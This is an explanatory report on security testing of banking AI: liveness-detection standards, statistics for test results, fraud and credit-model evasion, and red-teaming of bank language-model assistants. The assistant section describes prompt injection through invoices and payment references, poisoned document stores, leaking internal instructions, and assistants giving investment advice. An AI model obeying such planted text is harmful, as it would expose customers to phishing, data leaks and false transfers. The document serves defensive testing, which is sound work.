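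Better liveness detection may push fraudsters towards injection. According to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, the best systems easily recognise a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection is also easier to repeat, because a program can send manipulated video in bulk, whereas someone has to wear a mask for each application.

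Criminals attack these checks. The identity-checking service ID.me counted 80,000 attempts, but that figure doesn't measure how many succeeded or what they cost. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. The forecast comes from a buyers' guide that Biometric Update helped produce, so it is weak evidence of the scale of the problem.

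### Two error rates and three levels

The standard for presentation attacks is ISO/IEC 30107-3. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) is the second edition, which ISO still listed as current in June 2026. It defines two error rates for liveness detection, which test reports abbreviate as APCER and BPCER:

APCER = attacks accepted as genuine / all attacks of the same species

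BPCER = genuine people classified as attacks / all genuine attempts

In these tests, a species is a set of fakes made by the same method, such as paper masks of different people. A laboratory needs to measure both how often the software accepts fakes as real faces and how often it rejects real people, because software that rejected everybody would stop every attack. If the test also covers face matching, the laboratory counts how often the system accepts a fake as the victim.

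The standard sets no pass mark, so laboratories and certification schemes choose their own. The table gives the current limits used by iBeta, an American laboratory accredited under a NIST programme, as listed in its *ISO 30107-3 Presentation Attack Detection Confirmation Letters*.

| Level | Attacker's skill and materials | Time per species | Attacks that may succeed | Genuine attempts that may fail |
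|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No expertise, ordinary household or office equipment, up to $30 | 8 hours | 0% | 15% |
| 2 | Some experience, resin or latex masks, up to $300 | 2–4 days | 1% | 15% |
| 3 | Extensive experience, hyper-realistic masks | 7 days | 5% | 10% |

For a Level 1 liveness test, iBeta aims to make 150 attacks with each type of fake and alternate them with 50 genuine attempts. It chooses the attacks itself and adapts them to the product, for example by making a fake that can blink on request. Volunteers pose for the photos and casts, so the fakes are probably better than ones made from a stolen picture, which makes the test harder to pass. The time limit makes it easier, since testers can't spend months on a mask as a criminal can.

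A system could meet the 1% limit at Level 2 and still be weak against one species of attack. According to iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022), that test then consisted of 750 attacks with five species. If the limit applies to all attacks together, seven may succeed. If all seven used the same type of latex mask, that type would have a success rate of 4.7%. A bank should therefore ask the vendor for the results for each species.

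### What a confirmation letter covers

A product that passes gets a confirmation letter naming the product, its version, the type of test and the device that captured the images. The letter for one device, the BioStation 3, lists its firmware and algorithm versions and the test dates, 15 to 23 July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Suprema's BioStation 3 gets biometric PAD Level 1 conformance stamp from iBeta*.

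Vendors keep changing their software, so the version named in a letter matters. Cake by VPBank, a Vietnamese digital bank, has a Level 1 letter for version 1.0.0 of its face check and a Level 2 letter for version 1.0.8. Neither letter would cover a version 1.1. A bank that buys a face check should compare the letter with the version it will run, and ask whether its customers' phones resemble the devices in the test.

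The letter confirms that iBeta tested the product in line with the ISO standard. It does not certify that the product is secure, and iBeta stopped using the word "certification" for this test after an audit in 2019. iBeta publishes letters only with the vendor's written consent, so a product missing from the list may have failed or never been tested. The standard covers only attacks at the camera, so a Level 3 letter is not evidence that a product can detect injected video.

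### Zero successes in 150 attempts

Suppose each attack has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent. The probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is 1.98% after 150 failed attempts and about 1% after 300. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers. The bound is less reassuring than the 0% in the test report, because a ring that made 500 attempts with a 2% success rate would open ten accounts on average.

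Laboratory attempts are not fully independent, though. In 2022, iBeta's Level 1 liveness test used ten people and six species for 900 attacks, or 15 attempts per person with each species. If a paper mask of one person fails once, it will probably fail again in the same room with the same camera. In the extreme case, where all 15 attempts always have the same result, the 150 attempts per species amount to only ten independent ones and the bound rises to about 26%. The correct bound for one species lies between 2% and 26%. The laboratory could narrow this range by making fakes of more people, but repeating attacks with the same fakes would hardly help.

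### What the bound leaves out

Even a perfect sample would bound the error rate only for attacks like those in the test. ISO warns that error rates for one set of fakes cannot be assumed to hold for another. Fake fingerprints, for example, can vary in material, thickness and moisture, which makes tens of thousands of types possible, and results for those types would not apply to a new material.

In an ISO example with ten species, one system stops every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it stops 90% overall. Another stops 85% of attacks from each species. The first has the better average, but a fraudster who discovers the tenth species can use it every time. In 200 further applications, the fraudster would get past the first system 200 times and the second about 30 times. The first system is better only if the bank can block the tenth species in some other way.

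A laboratory that happened to test only the other nine species would miss this weakness. With 150 attempts for each, it would report no successes in 1,350 attacks, and the formula would give a bound of about 0.2%. That bound would be correct for a fraudster who used those nine species, but a real fraudster would choose the tenth. The bank can limit the damage by looking for the same face, device or background across applications, since the fraudster profits most by repeating what worked.

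### Results from independent tests

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) compared how well 82 programs detect presentation attacks from ordinary images, without special sensors. CyberLink's program rejected every attack in three video tests at a setting that accepted 99% of genuine people, according to ID Tech's *CyberLink Nabs Top Spot in FATE's Video Convenience Category*. Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several programs improved the results further.

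Realistic silicone masks were harder to detect. Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification* reports that only three programs refused fewer than 5% of genuine users in that test. The article treats 5% as the most that a working service can tolerate, whereas iBeta allows 15% at its first two levels. At those rates, a bank with 10,000 honest applicants a month would turn away 500 or 1,500 of them at the first attempt. NIST published its results in September 2023, so both the fakes and the software have had three years to improve.

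The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, requires at least 10,000 test verifications for its face verification certificate, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric IDV certification program*. In October 2025, Biometric Update's *BixeLab joins FIDO face verification program, certifies Aware* reported that Aware's system accepted 1.05% of more than 1,000 attacks and refused no genuine users in BixeLab's tests. Another laboratory found that iProov's system accepted no attacks and refused 0.14% of genuine users in more than 10,000 tests, according to The Paypers' *iProov's Dynamic Liveness solution earns FIDO Certification*.

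The 10,000 tests of iProov include genuine users, so dividing 3 by 10,000 does not give a valid bound of 0.03%. ISO cautions that different laboratories will not necessarily reproduce each other's error rates, which depend on the fakes and the testers' skill. Ranking iProov above Aware on these figures would therefore be risky.

Few products have passed Level 3, iBeta's hardest test. Yoti was the first company to pass, in January 2026, when several others were still trying, according to Biometric Update's *Level 3 PAD test from iBeta sets the bar for biometric liveness*. By mid-July, iBeta's list also included Level 3 letters for Incode and Shufti Pro.

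### Testing for injected video

Europe has had a specification for injection tests since November 2024, when the European standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099). The Swedish standards institute, SIS, approved its own edition under the same title in February 2026. In July 2026, Biometric Update called CEN's specification the only formal one in operation for injection tests. ISO is developing an international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, which it still listed as a working draft in June 2026.

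The 2025 draft of the successor builds on CEN's specification, but its figures may differ from CEN's and could still change. At the "substantial" level, the evaluator needs at least two methods of injection and ten kinds of injected material, such as replayed videos and deepfakes from a particular program. The work takes 25 person-days. The "high" level requires at least three methods, 15 kinds of material and 30 person-days. The evaluator also uses at least 300 attempts by genuine users to measure how often the product rejects them, and the draft recommends a limit of 15%.

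The draft sets no maximum success rate for attacks. An evaluator who gets past the product once and then repeats the attack has found a vulnerability. The evaluator rates the attack's difficulty in points, based on the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, access to the product and to the victim's face, and human supervision. The evaluator scores both discovering the attack and later exploiting it. The table applies this scale to two invented attacks on an unsupervised check, with the points for discovery first.

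| Factor | Face swap through a virtual camera | Purpose-built fake camera |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 3 | 10 + 4 |
| Expertise | 2 + 2 | 5 + 4 |
| Inside knowledge | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 |
| Equipment | 0 + 0 | 4 + 6 |
| Access to the product | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 |
| Victim's face, from social media | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Supervision | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Total | 10 (basic) | 41 (high) |

A product fails at the substantial level if the first attack defeats it, but passes if only the second does, because attacks with 40 points or more count as residual risk at that level. This is reasonable for a bank that expects ordinary fraudsters, but the rating can go out of date. If the inventor of the fake camera sells it with instructions, other gangs can skip the discovery work that accounted for 23 points. The vendor may also keep the evaluation report private, so a bank should ask to see it and check for vulnerabilities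 that did not affect the result.

A pass may also show little about whether a product can detect deepfakes. If the evaluator cannot get any injection method to work in the time available, the draft does not require testing the product with the injected material. The product would then pass because it blocked virtual cameras and tampered apps, but it might accept any deepfake from a fraudster who finds a new injection method.

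Random instructions give some protection against videos prepared in advance. If the software asks the applicant to turn either left then right or right then left, a fraudster with one prepared video has a 50% chance of matching the request. Choosing three different actions from six, in random order, gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possibilities and reduces that chance to less than 1%. Random instructions do not stop a live face swap, in which the fraudster performs the actions while software replaces his face with the victim's. Live swaps tend to have more visible flaws, so a bank could reasonably combine random instructions with software that looks for those flaws.

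### Could laboratories test fraud and credit models this way?

Laboratories could apply much of this method to fraud and credit models. They could report the share of attacks that succeed and the share of honest customers refused, and name the exact model version and threshold. The points system for injection attacks would also suit these models, because it requires the evaluator to state how much time, knowledge and access each attack needs. For a fraud model, the evaluator should also state the amount stolen.

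Large samples would be easier to obtain for tests of fraud models than for tests of face checks. ISO explains that automated tests are often impractical for face checks, partly because many systems use extra sensors whose signals are hard to store and replay. A tester with a copy of a fraud model and its feature code could run 100,000 altered payments without making physical objects such as masks.

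The main obstacle to similar tests of fraud models is the lack of a shared set of attacks. A laboratory can try a paper mask on any face check, but a payment designed to evade one bank's model depends on that bank's features and customers. *FraudBench* offers common datasets and rules, but only for models trained on public data. A laboratory could instead standardise the instructions, such as "split the theft into payments below the card's average", and have software calculate the amounts for each bank. It would need to keep some attacks secret so that banks could not train their models on all of them.

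The results would also be hard to compare, because banks use different inputs and thresholds. A model that stops 5% of honest payments will probably catch more attacks than one that stops 0.1%, even if it is no better at telling attacks from honest payments. Laboratories could follow NIST's approach and set every model to accept the same share of honest payments before counting the attacks that pass, though the banks' customers would still differ.

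A 0% limit would make little sense for fraud models. A mask is always a fake, but a 180-euro afternoon payment could come from a thief or the cardholder. The model may receive exactly the same features in both cases, so it can't stop every such theft without also refusing honest customers. Credit models have a similar problem when an applicant falsely claims an income that would be normal for someone else.

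Accrediting laboratories to test fraud and credit models would first require a standard for those tests. NIST's programme can audit iBeta's procedures because ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes what a presentation attack test must measure and report, and no equivalent document exists for fraud and credit models. Frequent retraining would also be a problem. iBeta's Level 1 test took four to six weeks in 2022, and if testing a fraud model took as long, a bank that retrained its model every two weeks would replace the tested version before the laboratory finished. To deal with this, the laboratory could give the bank automated attacks to run on each new version, and return occasionally to try new attacks.

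## Testing a bank's language-model assistant

A language-model assistant produces text rather than a score, and it may use software tools, for instance to look up a balance or prepare a transfer. Before each answer, the bank's software combines the bank's standing instructions, the customer's question and any relevant emails, documents or web pages into one text. The model cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets instructions into this text and the model follows them instead of the bank's. The attacker can type them into the chat or hide them in something the assistant will read later.

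Suppose a customer asks the assistant to summarise a plumber's invoice, and the invoice contains hidden text telling the assistant to end any summary with a bread recipe. A vulnerable assistant summarises the invoice and adds the recipe. The recipe is harmless, but the plumber has influenced the bank's software through a customer's ordinary request, without logging in.

Many assistants search a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and pass them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A poisoned retrieval store contains documents that an attacker planted to corrupt the answers. If an attacker adds a leaflet with false opening hours to the bank's store, the assistant may repeat them to every customer who asks. The leaflet doesn't need to contain hidden instructions to have this effect. Unlike poisoned pretraining documents, it takes effect without training,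 and the bank can stop the false answers by deleting it.

Security researchers have found injection flaws in real banks' assistants. Blue41, a security company, reports that text sent with a one-cent transfer could make a European bank's assistant show the customer a convincing phishing message. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a flaw in the assistant of the company's own business bank. The assistant could read customer data and trigger actions, and text in a payment reference could have compromised the banking session of a customer who asked for the month's transactions. The bank quickly fixed the flaw. Because researchers found both flaws while looking for weaknesses, the reports are evidence that the banks were exposed, not that theft occurred. But an attacker would need very little access, since almost anyone can send a bank customer a small payment.

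### Six financial applications in Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. The pilot paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the whole application rather than just the model inside it. The organisers did not ask to see the results, so the pilot is good evidence of how companies test these systems, but not of how secure the systems are.

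The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists six applications from financial companies or their software suppliers.

| Company and tester | Application | What the tester examined |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered, PwC | Drafts emails to wealth-management clients | Accuracy, consistency, completeness, coherence, engagement, internal rules |
| UOB, PwC | Answers staff questions from companies' public reports | Accuracy, consistency, completeness |
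| Unnamed wealth manager, LatticeFlow AI | Finds and summarises investment research | Accuracy, bias, harmful content, resistance to attempts to override instructions |
| Tookitaki, Resaro | Helps investigate money-laundering alerts | Accuracy, refusal of forbidden requests |
| Unique, QuantPi | Helps advisers research investments | Accuracy and relevance of search results |
| Unnamed insurer, Verify AI | Answers questions about road safety | Answers to questions generated from the source document |

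Security was a minor concern in the pilot. The main report's chart of risks lists inaccuracy for 15 of the 17 applications and security for three. Neither bank's test included attacks. PwC gave Standard Chartered's email tool unusual but plausible client records, which tested its reliability.

UOB had sensible reasons to put accuracy first. The AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) explains that only selected staff use the assistant, that it works from public documents and that users check its answers. Using public documents reduces the risk of a leak but does not prevent prompt injection. Staff ask the assistant about companies' financial statements and sustainability reports, and those companies have an interest in how the bank reads them. Testers could have inserted harmless instructions into a copy of one report and checked whether the assistant's answers changed.

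Resaro's test of Tookitaki's assistant was closer to a security test. The assistant chooses among software tools to answer investigators' questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) describes 300 test questions that covered all of these tools. Some were requests the assistant should refuse, such as requests for another customer's personal data or for tips on closing alerts automatically. These cover misuse by an employee, but not instructions hidden in the records that an honest employee asks about.

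LatticeFlow AI measured a "hijack success rate" using public collections of conversations in which users try to get round a model's instructions. For privacy reasons, it did not use the wealth manager's own prompts or documents, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Investment Insights For Relationship Managers* (2025). The result may help the firm choose between models, but it cannot show whether a planted research note would mislead the assistant.

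### Human and automated judges

A fraud model either passes a payment or stops it, but an assistant can word a wrong answer in many ways. PwC's test for UOB used several methods to score the answers. PwC put questions about ten public documents to a copy of the assistant on a separate test system. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, a program compared the answers with a key that PwC had prepared and the bank had reviewed.

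PwC also asked each question several times and measured how many of the answers agreed. If eight out of ten answers are "yes", the stability score is 80%. If the correct answer is "no", the assistant is fairly stable but usually wrong, so the testers could also measure the share of correct answers, which is 20% in this example.

For answers that gave reasons, one language model judged the output of another. The judge split each answer into clauses and searched the source document for passages relevant to each clause. It marked a clause as a contradiction if a passage conflicted with it, and as a hallucination if the search found nothing relevant. This is a reasonable way to check whether an assistant makes things up, but it would miss a poisoned document store, because a false answer copied faithfully from a planted document agrees with its source. To catch that, a tester needs correct answers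 from outside the store.

At Standard Chartered, PwC turned the bank's instructions for the tool into a checklist, and a judge model counted how many requirements each draft met. Human experts scored some of the same drafts to check the judge, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025). The case study does not report how often the experts and the judge agreed. PwC measured consistency by converting drafts for the same client into lists of numbers and calculating how similar the lists were, on a scale from −1 to 1. Two drafts could score close to 1 and still differ in one important figure, so the accuracy check is also necessary.

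Most testers in the pilot used both model judges and human reviewers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* counts 14 uses of model judges and 13 of human reviewers, though a table in the main report reverses these totals. The main report concludes that human review alone is too slow and costly for large tests, but that people have to calibrate the automated judges. In a guest article in that report, Leigh Bates of PwC warns that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the assistant, although PwC had not seen this in its own assessments.

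A judge's mistakes matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks extract data, and the judge catches all 10 but wrongly flags 2% of safe replies. It reports about 30 leaks, three times the true number. Reviewers can correct this by reading the flagged replies. To estimate how many leaks the judge misses, they also have to read a random sample of the replies it passed.

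Testers of 13 applications in the pilot had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. At UOB, confidentiality rules kept the real prompts out of the test, so the results were only a proxy for the working assistant's performance. The main report recommends testing the steps inside an application as well as its final output. Advai, for example, refined its attacks on a scam-checking service once it knew how the service passed work from one step to the next. The two PwC tests each took about 520 hours, while Resaro needed about 120. Model usage for the Standard Chartered test cost only a few hundred dollars, so almost the whole cost was labour.

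### An attack test at a Thai bank's technology company

The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports that these tests now cover AI agents and vulnerability to prompt injection. Singapore has announced a programme to accredit testers, which could give buyers some assurance that the testers are competent.

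A new case study, *Jingjai*, describes how the security company Vulcan attacked an internal assistant at KBTG, the technology arm of Thailand's KASIKORNBANK. The assistant, also called Jingjai, answers employees' questions about insurance and financial benefits, and should give facts but no recommendations. Vulcan made 1,276 test cases by combining 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four forms of language (Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters). It repeated identical attacks in separate sessions, recorded partial leaks as well as full ones, and added a few longer conversations.

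The assistant failed in at least two ways that matter to a bank. In one Thai test, it named specific shares when asked for the best ones to buy, which could count as regulated investment advice. In another test, written in Romanised Thai, it began to describe its internal process and how it retrieves information. An attacker could use such details to plan the next attempt, much as a fraudster benefits from knowing which features a fraud model uses.

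Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English. Vulcan did not publish the rates, but with only 319 cases in each language, a difference of, say, 13% against 10% could easily be chance. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but further analysis showed that the assistant had not understood many of them. A tester should therefore ask ordinary questions in each language first. If the assistant cannot answer those, its failure to follow an attacker's instructions is not evidence that it is secure.

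### Counting successful attacks

Testers should judge an attack by what the assistant discloses or does, rather than by how it describes its own behaviour. In an article for Corporate Compliance Insights, a tester who had models act as bank assistants describes replies that refused a request and then disclosed the information anyway. A judge that looked for refusals would have scored these as safe. Testers can instead put invented customers on the test system and count an attack as successful if an invented account number appears in a reply. If the assistant has tools, they should also check the system's logs to see whether it sent a message or prepared a transfer.

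The same attack can fail in one run and succeed in the next, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. CXM's *Enterprise AI Has a Security Problem That a Single Test Cannot Solve* reports that some models blocked an attack nine times and failed on the tenth. If an attack has a 10% chance of success each time, the chance of missing it is 90% with one run, 35% with ten runs and about 4% with thirty.

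Suppose a tester runs 100 attack scenarios ten times each, and 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, a success rate of 4%. If four scenarios succeed every time, the bank has four specific problems to fix. If 40 scenarios succeed once each, the bank has a general weakness, because an attacker who can try ten times could get in through two-fifths of the scenarios. The report to the bank should therefore give both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that succeeded at least once.

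Finding rare failures takes far more attempts than most tests include. Most testers in the Singapore pilot used a few hundred cases. If a failure occurs 0.01% of the time, it takes about 30,000 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, in line with the bound from zero successes, and about 92,000 to have a 99.99% chance. In a guest article in the main report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI claims that about 10,000 prompts are enough for 99.99% confidence, but they give only a 63% chance.

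Success rates also don't measure how much harm each successful attack does. Revealing a customer's transactions is much worse than revealing the assistant's opening instructions, but each counts as one success. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* proposes a score that accounts for the severity of a disclosure, any mitigating signals in the reply and how far several judges agree. A bank could instead keep the scoring simple and set separate limits for different types of failure, such as allowing no unauthorised transfers but tolerating a few leaks of instructions.

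The tester also needs to count the harmless questions the assistant refuses. For guardrails, the filters that block suspicious inputs and outputs, LatticeFlow AI reports one score for attacks blocked and another for harmless prompts let through. Suppose a filter scores 99% on both. An assistant that receives 100,000 ordinary questions a month would wrongly refuse about 1,000 of them, and an attacker who made 1,000 varied attempts could expect about ten to get through.

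A test result applies only to the version that the tester attacked. At the wealth manager in the pilot, engineers kept changing the document parsers, the ranking of search results and sometimes the model itself, so LatticeFlow AI recommended automating the tests. After each change to the model, instructions, tools or document store, the bank should rerun its stored attacks and also try new ones, as it would for a retrained fraud model. A rise from 12 successes to 15 in 1,000 attempts could be chance, but a rise to 40 almost certainly is not.

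### Defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated most of the published defences they examined. Leung (2026) uses this finding in *AI Red Teaming Techniques* to argue for adversarial testing before deployment.

Later evaluations suggest that the problem persists in newer models. According to CXM, TELUS Digital placed 34 models in a simulated bank assistant and sent them more than 620,000 attack prompts. Some models complied with harmful requests more than 90% of the time, and none was fully immune. The tests reported in Corporate Compliance Insights covered 24 models set up as bank customer-service assistants. All 24 failed at least some tests, with attack success rates from 1% to over 64%.

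The wide range suggests a bank's choice of model matters a great deal. But both studies tested models in simulated assistants, without a particular bank's filters, tools or access controls. A real assistant could resist attacks better because of its filters, or worse because it reads documents from strangers. The rates also depend on the attacks each study used, so 1% in one study and 5% in another would not prove the first model is safer.

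In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) found that models ranked differently when tested with single-message attacks than with attacks spread over a conversation. Customers normally have conversations with an assistant, so a bank that chose its model on single-message results alone could pick one that fails when an attacker keeps trying.

Published tests of actual financial agents are less informative about attacks. LatticeFlow AI (2026) assessed Unique's investment agent against guidance from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, and states that its report is not a certification. LatticeFlow AI's announcement describes checks on whether the agent's output is consistent and whether staff can understand and override it, but gives no attack success rates. Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, argue that voice assistants lack systematic security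 evaluations, although banks and other companies already use them, and propose a framework for attacking them in tests.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

A bank can protect itself even if an attacker fools the model, by using ordinary software to limit what the model's output can affect. For example, a payment system can reject any new recipient submitted by the assistant, whatever the model writes. Telling the model "never pay a new recipient" is less reliable, because the instruction is only more text in its input and an attacker may get the model to ignore it.

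| What the assistant can do | What an injection could achieve | A limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Read payments | Expose other customers' data | Access only to the records of the customer who is logged in |
| Send messages | Pass data to the attacker | Messages only to the customer's registered address |
| Prepare a transfer | Insert a false recipient or amount | Customer confirms on the normal payment screen |
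| Change contact details | Help the attacker take over the account | No access to this function |

Suppose hidden text gets the assistant to prepare a false transfer in 5% of attempts, and 10% of customers confirm it without noticing that it is false. Only 0.5% of attempts lead to a loss. If the assistant cannot prepare transfers at all, this attack fails, but customers lose a convenient service. The tester should check each limit directly by sending the forbidden command to the payment system, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. This test gives the same result every time and takes much less work than running thousands of conversations.

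The confirmation screen must take the recipient and amount from the payment system, not from the assistant, which could be fooled into describing the transfer wrongly. In the Singapore pilot, 12 of the 17 applications had a person in the workflow. But human review can also fail, because an employee who approves hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them closely.

Restricting what enters the document store protects against planted documents. At UOB, staff submit documents to a technical team, which validates and uploads them, and the application rejects files with sensitive information. These controls make it hard for a stranger to add a file, but they offer less protection against a genuine company report that contains misleading text, so users still need to see which document an answer came from.

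Limiting an assistant's permissions cannot prevent every harm. In Blue41's case, the assistant needed no power to move money, because the customer could be harmed by trusting a false message in the bank's own app. The bank has to treat text from incoming payments as untrusted and keep the assistant from presenting it as advice. Positive Security's case involved cross-site scripting, an old type of web flaw that lets an attacker's code run in a visitor's browser. Once that code ran in the customer's session, limits on the assistant alone might not have contained it. A test of a bank assistant therefore has to include the web page or app that displays its answers.

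### How much of the testing market concerns language models

Security testers now appear to advertise mainly language-model testing, though no market-wide count is available. Bishop Fox, Praetorian and most of the other security firms with public service descriptions focus on language models, and HiddenLayer's test of a fraud model is unusual among published cases. PwC also sells language-model testing to British banks, and its *Testing the untestable* describes PwC's test of a generative AI tool for staff at Virgin Money. The Singapore pilot can't be used to estimate language models' share of testing, because its rules required every application to contain a language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound.

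The Financial Conduct Authority's programme for live testing of AI in Britain covers risk management and monitoring in general, so taking part does not mean that a firm's models have been attacked. The second group of firms includes Barclays, Experian, Lloyds and UBS, with Advai as technical partner. FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA* mentions agents and small language models among the technologies involved.

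Commercial reasons probably explain much of the emphasis on assistants. Vulcan could attack Jingjai with techniques from its own library and needed no data from KBTG. Fewer than three Vulcan staff completed the work in about two weeks. To test a fraud model, a tester needs the bank's feature code, customer histories and domain constraints, and can reuse much less of the work for the next client. Boards and regulators also give more attention to a new assistant than to a fraud model that may have run for years without a visible failure.

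This emphasis does not match where banks' models already control money. A fraud model can approve a payment without anyone checking it, while most of the financial assistants in the Singapore pilot only gave information or drafts to employees. A bank that buys an "AI red-team test" should read the scope closely, because a tester could test only the chatbot and never send a payment to the fraud model.

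## Proving that a tree-based credit decision cannot be flipped

CoEvA2 failed to flip the decisions on the remaining overdraft requests, but a better search might have succeeded. A robustness certificate can rule this out for one decision at a time by proving that no change within a stated limit alters it. Tree ensembles suit such proofs because each tree has a finite number of leaves, the end points that hold its scores. A program can therefore, in principle, check every combination of leaves that an attacker could reach.

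### A proof with three trees

Suppose a lender adds up the scores of three trees and approves an application if the total is positive. Income and loan amount are in thousands of euros.

| Tree | Scores −1 if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income is below 40 | +1 |
| 2 | Income is below 45 | +1 |
| 3 | Loan is above 10 | +1 |

An applicant with an income of 38 and a loan of 8 gets −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the lender refuses him. If he can misstate his income by up to 1 but cannot change the loan, his stated income lies between 37 and 39. All of these values are below both 40 and 45, so the total stays at −1. This proves the result for every income in the range, including ones that no tester has tried.

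If he can misstate his income by up to 5, the range reaches 43. An income of 41 gives +1 − 1 + 1 = +1, and the lender approves the loan. The smallest misstatement that flips the decision is 2, because tree 1 changes its score at an income of 40.

A tester who found the income of 41 by trial and error would know that a change of 3 is enough to flip the decision, and the proof shows that a change of 1 is not enough. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on the smallest successful change, and a proof gives a lower bound. The upper bound can be far too high. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on a dataset of spam web pages. The attack's changes averaged 0.027 of a feature's range, about 35 times the true minimum, which averaged 0.00076. A tester who relied on that attack would have overestimated how hard the model was to fool.

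A proof can also cover every possible value of one input. With his income fixed at 38, the applicant gets −2 from the first two trees and at most +1 from the third, so no loan size will get him approved. Chen and colleagues use this idea to list the features that cannot change a decision on their own. A lender could use it to find the refused applicants who could not get approved by forging a payslip alone.

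### Turning the forest into an integer programme

The overdraft model in Luxembourg has 500 trees with up to 256 leaves each, far too many to check by hand. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the problem as an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. In the example, let *a* be 1 if the stated income is below 40 and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be the same for 45. With the loan fixed at 8, the programme is:

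minimise 2(1 − *a*) + 5(1 − *b*), subject to *a* ≤ *b* and 3 − 2*a* − 2*b* > 0

The solver minimises the change in income, which is 2 to reach 40 and another 5 to reach 45. The condition *a* ≤ *b* rules out an income that is below 40 but not below 45, and the last condition requires a positive total. Two combinations satisfy both conditions, one with an income of 40 (a change of 2) and the other with an income of 45 (a change of 7). The solver returns the smaller change, 2. If the tester limits the change to 1, the programme has no solution, which according to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) means that no adversarial example exists.

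For a full forest, the programme has one unknown for each distinct question and one for each leaf. Its constraints require exactly one leaf per tree, consistent with the answers. The tester can add domain constraints, such as a rule that a card has exactly one type. Some domain constraints don't suit a linear programme. A debt ratio, for example, divides one changeable amount by another, whereas an instalment is proportional to the loan amount if the rate and term are fixed.

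A tester can safely leave out of a proof a rule that limits which applications are possible. The proof then covers more applications than anyone could submit, and if none of them flips the decision, no valid one does. But the proof may fail because of an impossible application.

### Why an exact answer can take days

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even finding an input with a positive total is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a forest. Suppose the puzzle has 13 conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition becomes a tree that scores +1 if the condition holds and −13 if it fails. If one condition fails, the total is 12 − 13 = −1, so only an input that meets all 13 gives a positive total. A program that quickly found positive totals in every forest would therefore also quickly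 solve every such puzzle.

This describes the worst case, and real models vary widely. For a single tree, Chen and colleagues give an exact method whose running time grows in proportion to the tree's size. For ensembles, they compared the integer programme with their faster method, which gives a lower bound on the smallest successful change instead of its exact value.

| Dataset | Exact method, per record | Faster method, per record | Lower bound as a share of the exact value |
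|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.06 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 86% |
| Spam web pages | 47 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 66% |
| Forest cover | 355 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 79% |
| Particle physics | 68 minutes | 1.3 seconds | 79% |

None of their datasets concerned finance. Ghamizi and colleagues ran an exact solver, the Kantchelian attack, for 20 hours on HELOC, a public credit dataset, without getting a valid result. HELOC has half as many features as the Luxembourg bank's data, and the rules they imposed linked at most two features. They describe the method as using a SAT solver, which works on logical formulas, whereas the original uses an integer programme, so their version may have behaved differently. When a solver runs out of time without a result, it has not proved that the decision cannot be flipped.

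Newer evidence is more encouraging. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports exact solutions for random forests and XGBoost models that detect network intrusions. The attacker could change only features under his control and had to respect rules such as keeping a minimum no higher than the mean. Within those limits, the exact solutions confirmed that the models were robust, as ordinary attacks had earlier indicated. This may be because many of the trees' splits use features that the attacker cannot change, though the researchers did not verify this. That explanation would fit the result for online payments in *FraudBench*, where freezing such features removed nearly all of the attacker's power.

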